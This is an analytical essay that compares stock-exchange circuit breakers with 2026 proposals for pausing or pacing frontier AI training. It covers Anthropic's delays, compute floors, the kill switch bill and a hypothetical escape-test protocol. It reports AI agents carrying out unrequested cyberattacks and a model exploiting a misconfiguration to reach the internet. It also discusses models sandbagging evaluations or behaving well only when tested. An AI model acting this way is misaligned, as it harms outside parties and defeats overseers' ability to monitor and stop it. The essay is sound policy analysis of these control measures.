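The group concluded that the halts "appear to have had the intended effect of calming volatility". That conclusion has the same weakness as the European before-and-after comparison. Three of the halts also came just after the opening, when volatility is usually about to fall anyway. The SEC was right to treat this evidence as inconclusive when it made the rule permanent.

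The group had better evidence that the halts did no obvious damage. On the three mornings with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together traded about as many shares as opening auctions had in January, so the halts did not drive traders away. Most of the individual stocks that paused again soon afterward were rising, except on 18 March, when about as many were falling as rising.

The most useful comparison in the group's report is between reopening procedures. In March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe extended a trading pause when the reopening auction price fell outside its collar, and Nasdaq did not yet do so. Exchange-traded products without these extensions were more likely to pause again within both five and 30 minutes of reopening, although all the products had gone through the same market-wide shock on the same days. The exchanges list different products, which may account for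 some of the gap, but this is rare direct evidence that a restart condition reduces repeated halts. Nasdaq has since added extensions.

*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, an announcement by the World Federation of Exchanges, describes a separate study of the same four halts. According to a copy of the announcement on DerivSource, the study found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. The evidence is still limited to the same four days, and the federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in the result.

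### South Korea's ten halts in 2026

South Korea's exchange has halted its stock market far more often than the United States has. The halt on 6 November 2026 was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The United States had market-wide halts on only five days between 1988 and early 2025.

Each halt in the table came at Korea's first trigger, an 8 percent fall in the KOSPI, the country's main share index. The Korea Times' *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) covered the halt of 8 June, which came before the year's fifth halt on 26 June. CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers for sixth time* (2026) covered the halt of 7 July and gave the index level two minutes after the trigger as 7,404.48, which was 8.03 percent below the previous close.

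| Date | Number in 2026 | Trading stopped | Reported reason for the selling | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 4th or earlier | soon after the opening | losses in US chip stocks, strong US jobs figures | The Korea Times |
| 26 June | 5th | 12:10 p.m. | profit-taking in large technology stocks | The Korea Times |
| 7 July | 6th | 1:51 p.m. | doubts that AI-related earnings would last | CNA |
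| 13 July | 7th | 1:28 p.m. | new strikes between the United States and Iran | The Korea Times |
| 29 July | 8th | 12:31 p.m. | doubts about spending on AI | The Korea Times |
| 6 November | 10th | 9:03 a.m. | fears of slower data center construction in the US | The Korea Times |

Four of these halts came within five weeks, but that doesn't mean the first ones failed, because volatile days tend to cluster with or without halts. The reported reasons also include a military conflict, which a trading halt in Seoul could not have affected.

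The halt on 26 June also shows how much a circuit breaker depends on its reference price. The KOSPI had risen 5.42 percent the day before, according to Prokerala's *Seoul bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The 8 percent fall that triggered the halt erased that gain and left the index only about 3 percent below its level two days earlier. Measuring from an average of several closes would have made a halt less likely that day, but it would also have made the rule slower to respond after a steady climb, when the average lags behind the market.

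### The debate over sidecars

Korea also has a milder safeguard called a sidecar, which stops program trading for five minutes but lets everyone else keep trading. Program trading means computerized orders for many stocks at once, often to profit from a gap between the price of index futures and the prices of the stocks in the index. When futures drop first, these programs sell stocks and buy futures, which pushes stock prices down too.

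A sidecar for the KOSPI starts when the main index futures contract has been at least 5 percent above or below its previous close for one minute. A sidecar for the Kosdaq, South Korea's second stock market, requires futures to have moved 6 percent and the index 3 percent in the same direction.

*Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that the KOSPI had 49 sidecars by 23 September 2026, compared with 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis. The Kosdaq had 32, up from 19 in 2008. Neither market had had one since the start of September.

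The rules date from 2001, and Im reports that market experts consider them outdated. Algorithms now account for much more of the trading, and critics doubt that stopping program orders for five minutes does enough to contain volatility. They also object that the trigger does not distinguish a real threat to the market from a brief gap between futures and stocks, or from one very large order. If futures have dropped because of important news, stocks will have to fall too, and the sidecar only delays this. If a single large sale has pushed futures too low, five minutes may be enough for buyers to correct the price. The rule depends only on price, so it imposes the same pause in both cases.

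The number of sidecars alone is a poor reason to widen the 5 percent threshold. Because the thresholds have stayed the same, the count fairly measures how much more often futures made large moves in 2026 than in 2008, but it doesn't show whether any of the 49 interruptions helped. Frequent triggering may mean that the safeguard is too sensitive, or only that the year was turbulent. Thresholds that widened with volatility, as Hui Chen has recommended for circuit breakers, would have produced fewer stops in 2026, but they would also have let prices move furthest in the weeks when traders were under the most strain.

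The Korean record could support a much better test than a count. A sidecar triggers if futures stay 5 percent down for 65 seconds, but not if they stay there for only 55. Researchers could therefore run a near-miss study, comparing what stocks did next after very similar shocks with and without a sidecar. Sidecars offer more cases for this than market-wide halts do, especially if researchers pool both markets and several years. Ten market-wide halts are too few, and a sidecar will often have come before them on the same day, which makes the halts' separate effect harder to find.

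## Current proposals for halting AI training

An AI training run is a computation that may last for months. Thousands of chips process enormous amounts of text and other data while software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers first train the model to predict its data, a stage called pretraining, and later train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. They also use their existing models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, so some proposals restrict this research instead of the training run itself.

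Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Leading developers in several countries would also have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. Checking would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It could stop alone at once, but thought this would mainly change which company was ahead.

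In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn objected that Anthropic had named the three questions without answering them. What would alignment research, which tries to make models reliably do what people intend, have to achieve before training could resume? How well would researchers need to understand what happens inside a model, and who would verify it? Hahn argued that a pause without exit criteria only defers the problem. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic had said when it would join a pause but not when the pause should end.

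In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month halt so that people could develop safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought this made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers that worried him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared studying those dangers in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

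By September 2026, when he published that essay, he had changed his mind about slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to take more time to make their models safe, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

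### Anthropic's delays and waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also announced two delays that affect how Anthropic develops new models, and proposed two kinds of legal restriction.

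| Measure | What triggers it | How long it lasts | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | security and alignment fall short of the standard for the next model | at least six weeks | enough progress on both | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's trial wait before using a new model for capabilities research | a model that advances the frontier finishes training | 14 days | the clock | Anthropic |
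| Legal wait before such use | a new frontier model is significantly more capable | perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | the clock, which an agency could extend | lawmakers and the agency |
| Legal block on training or deployment | a model reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards | no fixed length | better safeguards | the government |

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had yet reached. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

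Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if its progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The delay therefore combines a minimum hold time with a restart condition, but Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met. The company said the delay had already helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

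One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement to disguise this, an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders can't settle the question from the announcement. Anthropic has given staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to its own employees'. Amodei's September essay called such evaluators the key to verifying promises of this kind.

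Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Some coverage confused this pause with the six-week delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. The release pause depends entirely on improving the classifiers and keeps finished models from customers, whereas the six-week delay postpones the training of a model that doesn't exist yet.

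The wait lasts a fixed 14 days. If Anthropic finishes training a new frontier model on 1 March, its researchers can't use it for work meant to make future models more capable until 15 March, so they have to continue with the previous model. They can still use the new model for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Training can continue during the wait.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei considered Anthropic's 14-day training delay an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The Straits Times reported that METR had found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. It also noted that the delay is much shorter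 than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. Anthropic may lengthen its own delay over time.

The legal version of the waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. It would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a phrase that would need a definition. If a company improved its model in ten small steps, none of them significant on its own, it might never have to wait. Measuring each model against the last one that completed the wait would close this gap.

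Amodei's other legal proposal is closer to a training halt. According to Johnson, he considered slowing AI development either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by blocking the training and deployment of models that lack matching safeguards. He was open to both but preferred the second because it would reward companies for making their technology safer. A new law could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause was warranted.

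He also wanted a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, doubted that any process could avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. Lifland supported the power anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

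### A pause, compute floors or a nine-month lag

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group had published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, just after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. The piece offered four tentative proposals for domestic rules, roughly in order of difficulty.

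The simplest proposal is a temporary government ban on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, and leave idle any they couldn't use this way. The ban would last until the government had rules under which training could resume, so its length would depend on how quickly officials prepared them. Companies could weaken the ban by generating training data in advance, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. If catastrophic capabilities still seemed far off, the group thought the government might do better to skip this step.

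The second option would let training continue on a much smaller scale. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for transparent safety research. A company with 100,000 chips could therefore use at most 5,000 for training new models and all other capabilities research combined. These minimums would have no expiry date. Outside auditors would check how each company used its chips, and the government could adjust the percentages after measuring how capable the models had become.

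"Transparent" means companies would publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. A regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, since many projects contribute to both. But a company would have little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety work if competitors could use the published results without paying for the research.

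But a company that had to publish its experiments might keep its best methods out of them, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggested starting with a floor of about 5 percent and raising it only if the arrangement produced useful safety work without too much progress in capabilities. When it modeled the 25 percent floor, it assumed that the safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. The company in the example would then progress as if it had 10,000 chips for capabilities research, twice as many as the rule allowed.

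The third option, an alternative to the second, resembles Amodei's waiting period but is much longer. Companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company finished a new model every two months, its researchers could not use the newest four or five. With a 14-day wait, they would lack just the newest one, for about a quarter of the time.

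With a nine-month lag, the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it. The lag would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. It would have the most effect if AI progress became very fast, because models nine months apart would then differ greatly in ability. People who doubt that progress will speed up so much could therefore accept the rule without giving up much. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model counted as AI research, and the group thought they could do this after some trial and error.

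The last option is a limit on risk. Independent assessors with access similar to employees' would estimate the danger from each company's plans, and the company would have to keep the estimated risk below a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company over the limit could switch to a safer but less efficient design or withdraw a model that had misbehaved, instead of stopping training.

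The AI Futures Project admitted that a 1 percent risk of catastrophe is enormously high. If three companies each took an independent 1 percent risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach about 40 percent in 17 months. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. The group chose its figure by estimating how much risk the United States could avoid while staying ahead of China, not by asking what risk the public would accept.

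It considered a well-run risk limit the best of the four options but the easiest to run badly. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors treat every company alike, and auditors can count chips more easily than estimate a small chance of disaster. In December, Lifland preferred limits on research compute to Amodei's safeguard-based blocks for the present, citing a recent post by the group on why such blocks were the wrong approach "right now".

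### How much time the delays would buy

Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the delayed model benefits from those improvements when training starts.

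Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, since a six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over competitors while hardly changing when the first dangerous model arrives.

The waiting periods do better because they slow the research itself. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long one would delay superintelligence.

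| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |
| Estimate by | Lifland | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |

The wait applies to each new model, so the total delay can be longer than one wait. The total delay remains fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days, a little over four times as long, delays superintelligence only about 3.4 times as much.

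Lifland's estimates for 60 to 90 days assume the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which he considered generous. Amodei's proposal covers only significant improvements, so its effect could be smaller. The 14-day estimates assume the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, although Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. All the estimates are highly uncertain, and the two sets agree partly because they come from the same model.

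Even so, they cast doubt on whether a waiting period alone could provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals as they stand would not provide it. The agency's power to extend the wait could matter more than the initial 60 or 90 days, but only if officials used it before progress became too fast.

### Proposals for a longer stop

Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

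Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. He points to two published plans for such a deal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A and another called Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. The pause would therefore end because of a diplomatic outcome, whether or not the technical problems had been solved. Amodei also favors coordination with China but does not want to stop first.

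Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. A technical condition like this keeps development from resuming merely because time has passed. But "much better" needs a definition before anyone can apply it, and the pause might never end if researchers failed to make enough progress.

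A fixed waiting period is easier to enforce but, as with trading halts, it can end before anyone has solved the problem. A company under commercial pressure might also treat the end of a 60-day wait as permission to proceed. Anthropic's pretraining delay avoids this by adding a condition, but Anthropic itself decides whether the condition is met and bears the cost of any further delay.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts the case for setting such an example voluntarily. Amodei argues that a leading company can draw competitors into a "Race to the Top" on safety. Mowshowitz replies that by staying in the lead, Anthropic also encourages them to race toward superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still far too low to make up for this.

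### The kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue in a security test. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026).

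Under a bill floated by US House lawmakers, the trigger for an emergency shutdown order is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* described the power as applying to deployed models that cause catastrophic harm, and put the revenue threshold for companies at $500 million a year.

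This makes the bill a poor substitute for a training halt. It responds to something a model has already done, whereas Amodei's proposed block could stop a company from training a dangerous model. The two could work together, because developers may misjudge a model during training and discover the mistake only after people start using it.

The bill was still in committee in September. By late November, Lieu had become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted Congress to pass it before the next Congress began, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that it was still unclear who would use AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified.

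### Whether any scheme is automatic

None of these schemes automatically stops a training run. Each either depends on a person's decision to stop or leaves training running.

The 14-day wait is the most automatic measure already in use, since it starts whenever a qualifying model finishes training. But Anthropic has to judge whether the model advances the frontier, and the wait restricts only how researchers use the model. Capability thresholds and a 1 percent risk limit seem more like circuit breakers, but evaluators would have to test a model or estimate its danger, whereas the S&P 500 is updated every second. An official would then have to order the company to stop.

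A company could also manipulate a capability score more easily than a single trader could manipulate a stock index. The AI Futures Project warned that companies might train their models to do badly on tests to avoid stricter limits. It thought auditors could usually detect this by training a model further on research tasks to see what it could really do, and by using other AI systems to review the company's work. Both checks take time, so a trigger that relied on them could fire well after the model had passed the threshold.

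Physically stopping an AI system is easier. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, who considers a local cutoff technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks stopping AI systems everywhere would be almost impossible, but that local action could have been enough for the incidents so far.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a more automatic design. Each data-center chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. If the messages stopped, training would halt even if nobody at the company cooperated. The authorities would still have to decide when to withhold the message, perhaps before they knew all the facts, and a fault in the messaging system could stop every chip that relied on it.

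Vermeer doubted that companies would use even a simple switch, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and helps their competitors. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond when something goes wrong. Without such policies, he said, they have "no prayer in a kill switch system".

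## Applying exchange halt rules to AI training

Several authors have adapted circuit breakers for AI, mostly to control AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites research on exchange halts and proposes similar halts for markets in which agents trade with each other. Agents that suddenly made far more transactions might first face higher fees or a cap on their requests. All non-essential activity would pause only in a wider breakdown, and full operation would resume after analysts had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

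*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which tests AI agents that trade stocks, recommends hysteresis by name, so that a passing spike doesn't set off a reaction. In its simulated market, when agents sold automatically after a 3 percent loss, 400 of 450 shocks led prices to fall by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own limits. It therefore recommends halting an agent that breaches its limit instead of making it sell. Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, wants governments to define trigger conditions for AI crises in advance and invest in circuit breakers and shutdown procedures.

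These proposals mainly concern systems that are already running. Applying the exchange rules part by part to a model in training is an interpretation that does not appear in them. It can be checked against one real case, in which OpenAI stopped some of its own training in the summer of 2026.

### A signal that arrives every few weeks

The S&P 500 has a new public value every second. The nearest equivalent in training is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do on tasks such as breaking into a test network. An evaluation can take days, the company may keep the result private, and the model keeps improving between evaluations.

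Suppose a company tests a model every two weeks and the model's score rises by 2 points a week, so it can gain 4 points between tests. If each test draws 300 tasks at random from a large pool and the model can do about half of the pool, this sampling gives the score a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the company's safeguards become inadequate at a score of 59, a trigger at 59 will often fire too late. For a 95 percent chance of firing in time, the trigger has to be at about 50, which allows 4 points for growth between tests and 5 for noise.

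In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares stopping only at the point of danger to driving toward a cliff and braking near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. The nine-point margin is a braking distance, but it works only if the company knows where the danger begins and how fast the model is improving. A sudden jump in ability could use up the whole margin between two tests.

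Companies can monitor a model's behavior much more often than they can test its abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small piece of the text it produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

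This resembles the limit state, in which trading in a stock pauses unless the stock recovers within 15 seconds. In both cases the default is to stop, but at OpenAI staff still have to carry out the stop. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. It can catch a model misbehaving, but it won't detect that a well-behaved model has become capable of something dangerous.

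Capability scores are easier to manipulate than prices, partly because nobody profits from correcting a false score. A trader who pushes a stock below its value loses money to whoever buys it. The AI Futures Project suggests combining many tests into one index and keeping some of the tests private, which makes it harder for a company to prepare its model for the questions.

### Stopping before the damage

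*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that monitors, however fast or numerous, cannot limit the chance of an irreversible disaster, and that only restrictions set beforehand can. Its example is a trading desk that blocks oversized orders before they reach the exchange, because nobody can undo a completed trade. The argument assumes that disasters strike at random whatever the monitors do. This is too pessimistic for AI training, where smaller incidents can warn of larger ones.

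US exchanges made a similar change, though, when they replaced the first single-stock breakers with price bands, which block bad trades. A training rule could work like a price band if each run received only enough computing power to reach its next test. The run would stop when it used up this allowance unless the model had passed, so a late or missing test would stop training instead of letting it continue.

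### Evidence does not gather by itself

During a trading halt, orders accumulate on their own, and the exchange usually has what it needs to restart within minutes. During a training halt, however, researchers have to produce evidence about the model by running experiments, which may take months or fail.

During a training halt, new chips arrive, researchers find better training methods, and competitors catch up. When training resumes, the model may improve faster than it did before the halt. The closest market equivalent is a halt during which sell orders pile up and no buyers appear.

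A minimum hold time is therefore less useful in AI training than in trading. A thirty-day hold gives staff time to investigate and keeps a company from rerunning a failed test overnight until it passes. But nobody knows how long it takes to make a dangerous model safe, so the hold can't replace a restart condition.

A halt also has to leave enough computing power for the experiments. OpenAI's recent training pause shows how this can work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI was forced to pause training by its agents' cyberattacks on outside companies, which it disclosed in July 2026.

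OpenAI evaluated a forthcoming model, Astra, and could not rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI acted on that doubt without waiting for a confirmed score.

The company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided project by project what could resume. It gave priority to safety and alignment work in the move to more secure systems. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about how the model behaved.

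This was a staged restart, and a more cautious one than the exchanges use. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several experts doubted that companies under competitive pressure would halt development when a model crossed a threshold. OpenAI did halt, which partly addresses this doubt, but it did so only after a serious incident and mostly for a short time.

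### Restarting when the score cannot recover

A stock price can return to its old level, but a model that has learned to break into networks will normally still be able to do it a month later. If training could restart only at a lower score than the one that halted it, much as a thermostat switches on and off at different temperatures, it would stay halted indefinitely unless the company removed the skill or trained the model to hide it.

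Restarting training has to depend on the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* takes this approach. If a model in development reaches a Critical threshold, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. These safeguards leave the model as capable as before but give it fewer ways to do harm.

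Risk after safeguards is much harder to measure than a price. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Westover doubts that outside auditors would solve the problem, because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under heavy pressure to continue, auditors might approve models they don't understand.

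One way to reduce this problem is to test a narrower claim, such as whether the model can escape the computers the company trains it on.

### A hypothetical protocol

The following protocol is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. A company is training a model on 100,000 chips, and outside evaluators run the tests.

| Part | Hypothetical rule | Closest US exchange rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | a test of 300 new hacking tasks every two weeks | the S&P 500, every second |
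| Trigger | a score of 50 percent or more | a 7 percent fall |
| Minimum hold | 30 days | 15 minutes |
| Restart condition | no escapes in 300 attempts | an auction price inside the collar |
| Restart | 10, 50, then 100 percent of planned chips, with another escape test after at least 10 days at each step | full trading after the auction |
| Failed test during the restart | back one step until engineers fix the fault | a new pause |
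| Re-arming | the trigger moves to 60 percent | the next trigger is a 13 percent fall |

In each escape attempt, the evaluators gave the model a task that would be easier to complete if it broke out of its secured environment. If the true escape rate were 1 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no escapes in 300 independent attempts. Completing 300 attempts without an escape is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent, at least for the kinds of escape the evaluators thought to test.

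#### A false alarm

The model scores 54, and training stops. Three days later, the evaluators discover that some of the tasks had leaked into the training data, so the model had memorized their answers. On tasks that hadn't leaked, it scores 44.

Under the rule as written, the halt still lasts another 27 days. If the model then passes every escape test, the company loses 30 days of training during the halt, 9 days' worth at the 10 percent step and 5 days' worth at the 50 percent step, for a total of 44 days. The company can use the idle chips to run older models for customers.

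Letting the company cancel the halt on day three would save nearly all of that time, but would also give companies a reason to look for faults in every test they failed. A safer exception would let only the evaluators cancel a halt, and only if the model scored clearly below the trigger on new tasks. Exchanges hardly face this problem, since a mistaken halt stops trading for only 15 minutes.

#### A true alarm

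This time the model scores 58, and a second test confirms it.

| Day | Test result | Share of planned chips afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | hacking score of 58 | none |
| 30 | 6 escapes in 300 attempts | none |
| 70 | no escapes | 10 percent |
| 80 | no escapes | 50 percent |
| 90 | 2 escapes | 10 percent |
| 110 | no escapes | 50 percent |
| 120 | no escapes | 100 percent |
| 130 | no escapes | 100 percent, restart complete |

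The company loses 107 days' worth of training. A fixed 30-day halt would have restarted the run while 2 percent of escape attempts were still succeeding. The step at 50 percent is also useful, because the model has kept learning since day 70 and finds a weakness it could not exploit earlier. Going back to 10 percent limits how much more it learns while engineers fix the fault. A stricter rule would stop training completely after any escape, and would be better if even one real escape could do serious damage.

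The protocol would fail if the model recognized the tests and behaved well only during them. Buyers in a reopening auction have to pay for the shares they order, but a model risks nothing by behaving well for a day.

#### A borderline score

Suppose the model's true score stays at 49 for 12 weeks. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a single test has a 37 percent chance of showing 50 or more. The table compares that rule with two alternatives, assuming test errors are independent.

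| Rule for triggering a halt | Chance per round at a true score of 49 | Chance of at least one halt in six rounds at 49 | Chance per round at a true score of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 50 or more | 37% | 94% | 75% |
| Two tests, both at 50 or more | 14% | 59% | 56% |
| Average of four tests at 50 or more | 25% | 83% | 91% |

Requiring two high scores prevents many false alarms but misses a model at 52 almost half the time. Averaging four tests gives fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single test, but takes four times the work.

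A false alarm at 49 does less harm than a false alarm in a market, because a model's score usually keeps rising during training. At 2 points a week, the model would pass 50 within days, so the halt would only come slightly early. A market that has fallen 6.9 percent may well recover, so a halt there could prove unnecessary. Training rules can therefore be set to halt more readily.

Noise in the test scores causes more trouble after training restarts. If the trigger stayed at 50, a model with a true score of 50 would have an even chance of another halt at every test. Training could then stop and restart repeatedly, which is called flapping, and each halt would last a month. Moving the trigger to 60 reduces the chance of another halt to less than one in 1,000 per test.

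The higher trigger leaves a gap like the one between the 7 and 13 percent triggers in the US market, and the escape tests are the only protection within it. With the same nine-point margin, the safeguards would have to be good enough for a model that scores 69, but the evaluators can test them only on the existing model.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposes a trigger that re-arms completely, so developers pause every time a model fails an evaluation. This gives more protection but needs a much less noisy test. OpenAI's experience supports keeping some trigger armed after a restart. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and the company paused some training again.

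### Rushing toward a trigger or staying below it

Traders who expect a halt sell early because they fear being locked in. A company that expected a halt could also rush, by training as much as possible before the next test. If it added 50,000 rented chips to its own 100,000, it could do 21 days' worth of training in 14 days. If the score rose in proportion, the model would gain 6 points between tests instead of 4 and use up part of the safety margin. The prospect of a halt would then bring the danger closer, as it does in markets. An open-ended halt would give the company a stronger reason to rush than a 30-day one.

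Random test dates would make it harder for a company to time a rush of training. Limiting how much computing a company can use between tests would work better, because a company that trained faster would reach its next test sooner.

A company could also train its model to just below the trigger and keep it there. Some stock traders seem to hold back in a similar way to avoid causing a pause. If the test measures danger well, the rule should have this effect, because the model stays at a level the safeguards can handle. But if the test covers only hacking, the company can keep the hacking score at 49 while making the model much better at designing its own successor. It could also divide the work among several models, none of which reaches 50 alone.

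Vague definitions would give companies more room to do this. Lorica asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. A company could arrange its research around whichever answer the regulator gave.

### Training outside the rule

When trading in a European stock halts on its main exchange, it nearly stops on other exchanges too. AI companies don't depend on each other this way, and when one stops training, its competitors have more reason to continue.

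A halt can also lose some of its effect if staff move the idle chips to another run within the company. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get around almost any limit on AI research by using computing power that nobody monitors. Lifland wants companies to report regularly how they use their chips and auditors to check the reports. The hypothetical protocol would need such reports too, because without them nobody outside the company could tell whether a run was using 10 percent or 50 percent of its planned chips.

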